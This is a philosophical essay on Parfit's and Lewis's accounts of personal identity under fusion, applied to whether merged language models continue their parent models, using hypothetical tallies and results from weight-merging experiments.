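Parfit gives no rule for counting links and no weights for the different kinds. A wedding might count as one memory or a hundred. Suppose that an ordinary day carries 1,000 links, of which 600 are memories and 400 are traits, desires and intentions. A fusion that kept every memory and nothing else would pass with 600, while one that kept only character would fall short of half with 400. Counting traits more finely and memories more coarsely could reverse the results. Parfit also says only that half is enough, not that 45% would be too little.

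The figure measures how much of an original remains, regardless of what else the fused person has, so Ben's memories don't reduce Anna's score. Both originals could pass with 100%. If the fused person could hold only as many links as one ordinary person, and Anna and Ben had none in common, an even split would put each exactly at the threshold.

The definition also leaves open whether general abilities count. Later in the book, Parfit imagines people who reproduce by dividing. Quinquagesima, the fiftieth, has inherited the ability to speak and swim from Eve, the first, along with knowledge that everyone in the community shares. These are direct links, but Parfit says they are not "distinctive", because they don't set Eve apart from anyone else. Similarly, if Anna and Ben both speak English, the fused person's English is poor evidence that anything particular to Anna has survived.

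The speed of the fusion also matters. When fusion happens in one night, there is only one step between Anna and the fused person, so continuity requires strong connectedness across that step. A slow fusion could remain continuous at every step and still end with nothing distinctive of Anna. Parfit gives an extreme example that involves only memory. Suppose that in two days he will remember only what he experiences tomorrow. Tomorrow he will still remember today, so the chain is unbroken, but the day after he will have lost all memory of his life up to now. Most people would deeply regret that, so he concludes that connectedness matters as well as continuity.

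Parfit imagines beings who fuse every autumn and divide every spring. Continuity passes along chains, so one of these beings could be continuous with two people from a year before, four from two years before and 1,024 from ten years before. We could infer very little about any one of those people from this continuity.

### The right kind of cause

A belief can match a past experience without being a memory of it. Parfit imagines a climber knocked unconscious in a fall. His companion shouted something just before the fall and later tells him what it was. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but his apparent memory comes from the conversation.

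Psychological theories of identity require psychological continuity to have the right kind of cause, and Parfit distinguishes three versions of this requirement. On the narrow version, only the normal cause counts, which for memory includes the continued existence of the brain. On the wide version, any reliable cause counts, and on the widest, any cause does. If a machine scans a traveller's brain and body, destroys them, and builds an exact replica on Mars, the replica is the traveller on the wide and widest versions but not on the narrow one.

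Parfit doesn't think we need to decide whether psychological continuity must have its normal cause. He compares the question to whether someone with artificial eyes really sees. If the eyes reliably give the same visual experiences, the person has something as good as seeing, whatever we call it. He argues likewise that continuity with an abnormal cause is as good as continuity with a normal one. Someone who rejects that argument will conclude that many fusions fail because of their cause, however many psychological links they preserve.

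### Why the fused person can't be both originals

Identity is transitive, so if the fused person were the same person as both Anna and Ben, then Anna and Ben would have been one person. They were two, so the fused person can't be both. The fused person might be just one of them, but if each contributed equally, there is no reason to pick Anna over Ben. Parfit thinks it is best to describe the fused person as neither.

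The fused person can be continuous with both Anna and Ben without any such contradiction. Chains of continuity run in only one direction of time, so no chain goes forward from Anna to the fused person and then back to Ben. The fusion condition can therefore be met even though the fused person can't be identical to both originals.

Under the 1971 version of Parfit's criterion of identity, X and Y are the same person if they are psychologically continuous and no contemporary of either is continuous with the other. Ben is a contemporary of Anna and is also continuous with the fused person, so the criterion gives no ground for saying that the fused person is Anna.

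Parfit responds to the apparent conclusion that fusion kills both people by starting with the opposite case, division. He imagines that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and that both resulting people have his character and apparent memories. He would have survived if only one transplant had worked, so he asks how "a double success" could be a failure. He can't be identical with two different people, but he argues that his relation to each contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, which would mean that identity isn't what matters.

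In fusion, what matters in survival can also hold to a degree. The fused person differs from both Anna and Ben, so fusion is easier to call death than division is. But Parfit points out that few people think of a change in their character or desires as dying, and many pay for treatments that produce one. Anna could also choose her fusion partner as carefully as she would choose a spouse. Parfit concluded in 1971 that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive.

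In 1984 Parfit rejected the idea that keeping half the usual psychological connections is half as good as survival. The value of a fusion to someone depends both on how closely she is connected to the fused person and on what she thinks of that person's features. Suppose hypnosis removed Parfit's laziness, untidiness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and memories of a wretched life. He would be much less connected to his later self but better off. If only socialism and Wagner gave his life meaning, however, fusing with a Wagner-hating Conservative might be nearly as bad as death, even though he would lose no memories.

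### Lewis's overlapping persons

David Lewis tried to keep the common-sense belief that identity is what matters. He agreed with Parfit that psychological continuity and connectedness matter, and called them the R-relation. But he took a person to be a long series of brief stages, all R-related to each other, to which no other stage could be added without breaking that pattern. Two such series can share stages, as two bus routes can share stops.

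On this account, when someone divides, two people existed all along and shared their stages until the division. *Survival and Identity*, a chapter of teaching notes on Lewis's theory, treats fusion as the reverse case. Anna and Ben each have a series of stages that runs through their own earlier life and continues through the fused person's life, so the two series are separate before the fusion and share every stage after it. Anna and Ben both survive in the full sense of identity, and they remain two people, although anyone who met them would see only one person.

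Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, argues that this doesn't reconcile the two beliefs. In his example, two people, C₁ and C₂, share a stage before a division, and that stage is R-related to C₂'s later life. If the R-relation is what matters in survival, C₂'s later life gives C₁ what matters. But Parfit objects that C₂ is "the wrong person". C₁ has the R-relation to that later life without being the person who lives it, so the R-relation and identity can't both be what matters.

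Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, supposes that C₁ dies soon after the division while C₂ lives for many years. He argues that the stage they share before the division does the thinking for both, so it can't contain a wish for C₁'s survival alone. The nearest wish it can contain is plural, either that at least one of us survives or that all of us do. Lewis thinks the weaker wish is the relevant one, and C₂'s survival satisfies it. He concedes that his reconciliation fails if people mainly want the stronger one.

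This objection has less force against fusion. Before they fuse, Anna and Ben share no stages, so each can have an ordinary wish to survive, and all the later stages that are R-related to Anna are hers. The mismatch appears only when the fused person quasi-remembers Ben's childhood, which Anna never lived. But Lewis's account still has trouble with degrees of connectedness, which Parfit thinks vary more within ordinary lives than Lewis allows. If a fusion left Anna with a tenth of the usual links, Lewis would need a way to decide whether the later stages were still hers.

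### When fusion is death, and when the brain decides

The argument that fusion ends both originals has two premises, that survival requires identity and that the fused person is identical with neither original. Parfit accepts the second but denies that identity matters in this way. Lewis accepts the first and denies the second. Anyone who accepts both has to conclude that Anna and Ben cease to exist, however much the fused person remembers.

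Someone who believes that a person is a soul, or something else separate from the brain and its experiences, could reach any conclusion about whether one mind continues two. The answer would depend on what happened to the two souls, and we might not be able to tell that from memories.

Other philosophers think a person's survival depends on the body. Under what Parfit calls the Physical Criterion, a person continues to exist if enough of their brain continues to be the brain of a living person, and this continuity doesn't branch. Bernard Williams argued for a bodily requirement by imagining a man who is psychologically continuous with the dead Guy Fawkes. If that made him Fawkes, a second such man would be Fawkes too, but they can't both be Fawkes. Williams concluded that even a single such man wouldn't be Fawkes without Fawkes's body. Parfit answers that each of the two men has the same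 relation to Fawkes that a single successor would have, and that this relation is what matters.

The views have different implications if the fusion is lopsided. Suppose surgeons copy Ben's memories and traits into Anna's living brain, leave most of her psychology in place, and destroy Ben's brain. The table compares this case with Parfit's and shows which original person the fused person would be identical to.

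| View | Two bodies grow into one | Ben copied into Anna's brain |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Criterion | Neither | Anna |
| Psychological, normal cause only | Neither | Anna |
| Psychological, any reliable cause | Neither | Neither |
| Lewis's shared stages | Both | Both, if copying is an acceptable cause |

Parfit discusses only the first of these fusions, and the verdicts on the others follow from the definitions. The fused person in the third row may be strongly connected to each of the original people, so "neither" there doesn't mean that both have lost what matters.

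### Memory or character

Locke thought that personal identity depends on memory, so a person can't have committed a crime that they don't now remember committing. Parfit objects that people forget things they did, such as putting on a shirt that morning. Chains of memories repair Locke's view for ordinary forgetting, but complete amnesia breaks the chain. Parfit therefore adds the other psychological links, and he allows that they may be important enough to preserve identity when memory has gone. He notes that most people with amnesia still know many facts and can speak and swim. Under his later distinction, those abilities would not count as distinctive, so an account based on character also needs the person's particular loves, aims and traits.

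This difference matters whenever a fusion causes memory loss. If the fused person recalls both lives but has a blend of the two characters, as in Parfit's story, that person is continuous with both originals on an account centred on memory, but might not be on one centred on character. If the fused person keeps what was distinctive in both characters but recalls neither life, the results are reversed. Parfit's own account includes both kinds of link but has no rule for weighing one against the other, so it gives no clear answer when most of one kind is gone.

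His 1971 paper calls memory "the most important particular relation" because people find it so easy to believe that any description of memory must refer to identity. That makes memory important to his argument, but it doesn't imply that losing a memory matters more than losing an ambition.

In a fusion, character is also harder than memory to trace to one person. Anna's memory of a particular afternoon is hers alone, unless Ben was there, but they may both be generous. The fused person's generosity then continues a trait of each, but it would look the same if the fusion had kept nothing of Anna. An account centred on character therefore has to rely on the traits that Anna and Ben did not share, and in Parfit's story those are the most likely to cancel out.

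## Whether merged models meet the fusion condition

Nobody has shown that a language model has memories or a character in the sense that matters for persons. But if a model's stored facts and episodes count as its memories, and its skills and habits as its character, we can ask whether a merged model meets the fusion condition by being psychologically continuous with both parents. For most merges, the answer depends on whether we count what all copies of the base model share.

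### What would be fused

The question assumes that the mind, if there is one, belongs to the weights. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that a person chatting with a language model is talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of that conversation, not to the model or the hardware. On that view, averaging two models' weights would not fuse two such entities; fusing them would presumably mean combining their conversations. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports that Birch rejects this view, which he identifies with Parfit's.

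*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a model as an abstract function fixed by its architecture and weights. Such a function never changes, so merging creates another model and leaves the parents as they were. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses research that distinguishes six ways of framing an AI self, including by weights, lineage and character. The merged model is a new individual under the weights framing, while the lineage framing groups it with both parents, but also with every other copy of the base model. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls AI identity an unsolved problem and gives the hypothetical case of an agent that gradually receives new weights, instructions and conversations.

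The merging experiments concern content in the weights, so they are relevant to the fusion condition only if the mind is in the weights. Merging also leaves the parents' files intact, so hospital A's copy can keep running alongside the merged model. On Parfit's 1971 criterion, that alone would stop the merged model from being A, but it doesn't affect the fusion condition, which requires only continuity.

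### How averaging reverses Parfit's case

In Parfit's story, the person who wakes after Anna and Ben fuse remembers both lives but has a blend of their characters. Weight averaging tends to do the opposite, keeping the abilities both parents had and losing the particular memories only one had. Ben's absence from Anna's wedding doesn't weaken her memory of it after they fuse, since only an opposing trait can have that effect. But if one parent model never learned a fact that the other did, averaging them pulls the merged model halfway back towards the base model's answer.

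The reversal is incomplete, because distinctive skills fade too, as the shortcuts did when Zaman and colleagues averaged their BERT copies.

Like Parfit, Sotala and Valpola (2012) assume in *Coalescing Minds* that memories survive fusion. They imagine Albert and Bob merging into "Albob", who remembers doing what each of them did and may well feel like both. On some psychological theories, they say, both sets of memories are enough to make Albob both men, while other theories also require the original thought processes. Theories that forbid branching might treat him as a new person.

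Sotala and Valpola propose pooling memories by combining the synaptic changes that result from each mind's thinking. They have in mind several thought processes that share one set of synapses while they learn, and they expect a brain and its artificial extension to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to grow together. This is closer to training a common model than to averaging two finished ones. Adding task vectors also combines changes, but those changes are made separately, and the merging experiments show that adding them can destroy much of what they stored.

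### A tally

Suppose each parent holds 1,000 items of memory and character, 900 from the base model and 100 that it learned after the split. The merged model keeps all 900 shared items and 14 of each parent's own 100. These numbers are invented except for the 14, which is the midpoint of the 12–16% of added recall that merges of sixteen or more Wikipedia adapters kept. The true figure is uncertain and could be zero.

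The merged model keeps 914 of A's 1,000 items, so it is 91% connected to A. Parfit's threshold is half the connections that hold over an ordinary day. If all 1,000 would hold over an ordinary day, the merged model easily passes. If we count only what A learned after the split, the merged model is 14% connected to A and fails.

Assuming that all 900 shared items survive is generous. One merge of Qwen2.5 models lost about one in seven of the general knowledge answers that a parent had given correctly. A loss on that scale would leave 785 items, or 79%, which still passes. If a merged model keeps every shared item and 14% of what a parent learned after the split, the count over all items fails only if that later learning makes up more than 58% of the parent's content. A copy that hospital A had fine-tuned for a few days would be far below 58%, but an assistant that had trained separately for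 years might exceed it.

There is a good case for counting every direct psychological link, including links that other people have too. Parfit's definition of connectedness counts them all, and someone who woke up with all their private memories of the past year, but no language or general knowledge, would have lost far more than someone who had merely forgotten the year. Parfit did suggest giving distinctive links more weight, but Gustafsson, in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, sees a risk of circularity, because one must already know who the different people are to know which links differ between them.

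That circularity is less of a problem for networks. An engineer can tell two training runs apart by their files, and can list what each learned after the split, without deciding whether they are two minds. The fusion condition also applies to these two particular parents, which differ only in what they learned separately, so the count over each parent's own items is the better one.

Gustafsson also doubts the threshold. He thinks an account of what matters in survival should allow for degrees, though a threshold may suit identity, which is all or nothing. On that view, no threshold applies, and 14% is a weak connection to what was particular to A.

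### Copies that took no part

Suppose hospital C trained a third copy of the same base model, and the merge didn't include it. The merged model would still have 900 of C's 1,000 items, so it would be 90% connected to C, compared with 91% to A. If 91% were enough to show that the merged model continued A, 90% would be enough to show that it continued C. The unmerged base model is also 90% connected to every copy, so connection through the base model can't show that these two parents fused. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, observe that related AI instances could be more closely related than distant parts of one person's life, so a high overlap is no sign of a single mind.

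Someone could reply that human continuity also rests largely on common traits. Anna's ability to speak English helps connect her to tomorrow's Anna, although millions of other people speak it. But Anna will speak English tomorrow because she speaks it today, not because other people do. The reply therefore holds only if the merged model's shared items come from parent A.

Whether a merged model meets the fusion condition may depend on how the engineer computes the merge. Averaging the parents' files directly, as (θ_A + θ_B)/2, takes half of each base weight from A's file and half from B's. Adding half of each parent's update to the base file, as θ₀ + (τ_A + τ_B)/2, takes the base weights from the base file, because computing an update removes that parent's copy of them. Both procedures give the same network, apart from rounding, so it would be strange if one continued A's general knowledge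 and the other didn't.

Even in a direct average, replacing A with C would leave the same 900 items in place. The reply may justify counting common abilities towards A's continuity, but evidence that A was part of the merge has to come from the other 14 items.

### Chains through a common ancestor

A more permissive account would let a chain of links run back from A to the base model and then forward to the merged model. Gustafsson examines this idea using Parfit's example of a sleeping pill that erases memories of the last half-hour before sleep. If only memories count as links, no chain runs forward from a person in that half-hour to the person who wakes, but one does run back to the time before the half-hour and then forward to the morning. Taking the pill seems trivial compared with dying, which suggests that chains may run backwards.

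A's copy would be in a similar position if the merge erased everything the copy had learned. The base model corresponds to the person before the half-hour, A's training to the half-hour, and the merged model to the person who wakes. Sotala and Valpola mention minds that would view the deletion of one copy as no different from brief amnesia, and such a mind would have little to fear from a merge.

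But if chains may run backwards, the two people produced by a division, Lefty and Righty, are continuous with each other, because each has links to the person who divided. Gustafsson finds it implausible that Lefty should care about Righty's future the way people care about their own. Parfit, in his reply to Lewis, also says that the two are not R-related. For models, A and B would be continuous with each other before anyone merged them, and the merged model would be continuous with C, so the fusion condition would be trivial.

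Chains should therefore run only forwards, so C is ruled out. Gustafsson thinks defenders of the psychological account then face a further problem. They must count lasting beliefs and desires as links, because otherwise taking the sleeping pill would be as bad as dying, and they must then specify which causes make two beliefs count as linked. He concludes that the only plausible version requires a continuing brain.

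Another response is that A and B were never two minds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, say it may be unclear whether a nearly exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. Pruss (2018), in *Causation and memory theories of personal identity*, lists four things that might happen when persons merge:

- one particular person continues, though we don't know which
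- there was only one person all along, wholly present in two places
- there was only one person, half in each place
- the fusion ends the original person and a new one begins

The second option is hard to believe of Anna and Ben, who led separate lives, but easier to believe of two copies of a model that have trained separately for a day. Merging them would be like reconnecting the halves of Parfit's brain after the exam he imagines, and any knowledge lost in the merge would be ordinary forgetting. The fusion condition also wouldn't apply, because there would not be two originals. This becomes less convincing the longer the copies train apart.

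### Character and amnesia

Accounts that base continuity on character seem more favourable to merging, since shared skills survive it well. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) treats merging agents as an analogue of fusion and draws on Oliver Sacks's case studies of memory disorders. Patients with severe amnesia kept aspects of themselves through procedural memory, emotional continuity and the people around them. A merged model that had lost A's notes but still wrote letters as A did might seem to be like these patients.

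The comparison is weak because the patient keeps a particular character, while the averaged model best preserves what both parents shared, most of which C has too. If the patient had a twin with exactly the same character, nobody would think the patient had become the twin, because the patient still has the same brain. A merged model has no obvious equivalent of that brain. Even a continuing brain would not be enough for Parfit, who thinks that without psychological continuity it might preserve identity but not what matters.

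A character-centred account would support the merge if traits peculiar to each parent survived, but the merging experiments barely test this. The closest evidence comes from planted habits, which disappeared in the BERT merges but survived when they were fingerprints trained to be unusually strong. A trait that only one parent acquired therefore seems about as likely to survive as a fact that only one parent memorized. If both assistants had inherited a patient manner from the base model, the merged model would probably be patient too, but C would also have inherited that manner.

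### Content that needs outside help

A quasi-memory has to seem like a memory to whoever has it. A merged model that never produces A's note, however anyone asks, has no such apparent memory, even if a trace of the note remains in its weights.

When hospital B uses its own weights to recover A's copy from the average, the recovered copy reproduces the note, but the merged model still doesn't. A stored mask may not help either, because the mask itself might supply the answer, just as the companion told the climber about the shout.

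Rescaling the update is a better case, because the scaling factor is a single number and can't contain a patient's name. Anything the model recalls after rescaling must already have been in the merged weights. A heavily sedated woman still remembers her wedding in some sense, although she can't recall it until the drug wears off. If halving an update is like sedating the model, the average of Liu and colleagues' two parents kept about 65% of what the two had learned between them, which is the share the merged model recalls with the updates at full strength. If rescaling creates a different model, the average kept only about a fifth.

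The sedation comparison is not very convincing, because the woman will recover without help and still have those memories, while the averaged model will keep giving wrong answers until an engineer changes its weights. It seems better to say that the averaged model could be turned into one that remembers.

### Whether averaging is the right kind of cause

If any cause is acceptable, every item that A passed on to the merged model counts. If the cause must be reliable, the answer is less clear. Averaging is deterministic, and in the linear model it reliably passes on strongly learned facts. But an average of two finished models passed on only about a fifth of what the parents had learned, which is too low to count as reliable.

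An item must also come from the right source. In *What Matters in Survival*, Savage (2018) says that a quasi-memory must come from the person's psychological predecessor, since otherwise a random lookalike could count as continuous with someone. A correct answer about A's patient would therefore not count if it came from the combined effect of the other parents, as may happen in a merge of 51 models.

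Gustafsson argues that even real dependence can be too trivial to matter. Suppose Lefty publishes a philosophy paper that persuades Righty to adopt many of Lefty's most basic beliefs. Righty's beliefs now depend on Lefty's, but Lefty has no more reason than before to regard Righty's future as his own. B's copy could likewise learn facts by training on text that A's copy had written. Averaging is a closer link than reading because it transfers A's stored changes without any text in between. But anyone who accepts averaging and rejects reading as the right kind of dependence still has to explain why that difference matters.

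Under the narrow version, a model must keep its knowledge through the normal cause, which is that someone loads the same file again. Bostrom and Shulman think that moving a mind from one computer to another can give it what it has reason to want from survival, but a model made by averaging its parents' weights is not a copy of either parent. It fails the narrow version unless averaging could become a normal cause, as it arguably is for a system trained by federated learning.

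### Capacity and joint training

In the Wikipedia experiment, the obstacle to fusion was the merging rather than a limit on what one network can hold. Such a limit would make fusion impossible by any method, but an adapter the same size as one parent, trained jointly on all the articles, kept 94% of the added recall. On the tally, this is 94 of each parent's own 100 items instead of 14. Joint training did less well on company reports and support notes, so space or training time may matter more there.

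The jointly trained adapter, however, is not a fusion of the separate adapters. It learned from the articles and would have been the same if nobody had trained the separate ones. Like a student who has read the same books as Anna and Ben, it got none of its knowledge from a psychological predecessor. Training on logs of the parents' conversations would be closer to fusion, because the memories would depend on what the parents did. Even then, the memories would come through a written record, much as the climber's came through a conversation.

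### Merges of two and merges of many

Fusion in Parfit's sense involves two originals, but the 14 in the tally comes from much larger merges. The table uses the same 900 shared items but takes the number of surviving items from different experiments. The two-parent figures come from the facts Liu and colleagues taught, minus what the base model could already answer. The other experiments measured recall differently, so small differences between rows mean little.

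| | Own items kept, out of 100 | Connection over all 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no merge | 0 | 90% |
| Sixteen or more parents, merged | 14 | 91% |
| Two finished parents, averaged | 20 | 92% |
| Two finished parents, updates added in full | 65 | 97% |
| Two parents trained for merging | 93 | 99% |
| Joint training | 94 | 99% |

The connection over all items is at least 90% in every row, including the one with no merge, so it can't distinguish a successful fusion from a complete failure. On the count over own items, the plain average of two finished parents fails. Adding the parents' full updates together passes, but only narrowly for the parent that fared worse, which kept 51% of its facts. The best two-parent merge recalled 86.6% of the facts and passes for both parents, though it required restricted training and parents that had studied different material. If memory counts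 and averaging or adding is an acceptable cause, that merge comes closest to meeting the fusion condition, at least for isolated facts. Nobody has run the equivalent test on episodes from the parents' own histories.

Each parent has to meet the fusion condition separately, so a good average across parents isn't enough. When Liu and colleagues merged four parents trained in the same careful way, the merged model kept 56% of the facts from two of them and 3% from another. At best, that merge continued only some of its parents.

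*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes a "fission-fusion monster", a humanlike AI system that divides and merges at will, and asks how many votes it should get. Sotala and Valpola ask whether a merged mind is bound by contracts that its predecessors signed. Both questions are harder if the merged mind remembers being each of its predecessors. A model made by simply averaging the weights of sixteen assistants probably wouldn't have those memories, and it might not even recall that one of the assistants had signed a contract.
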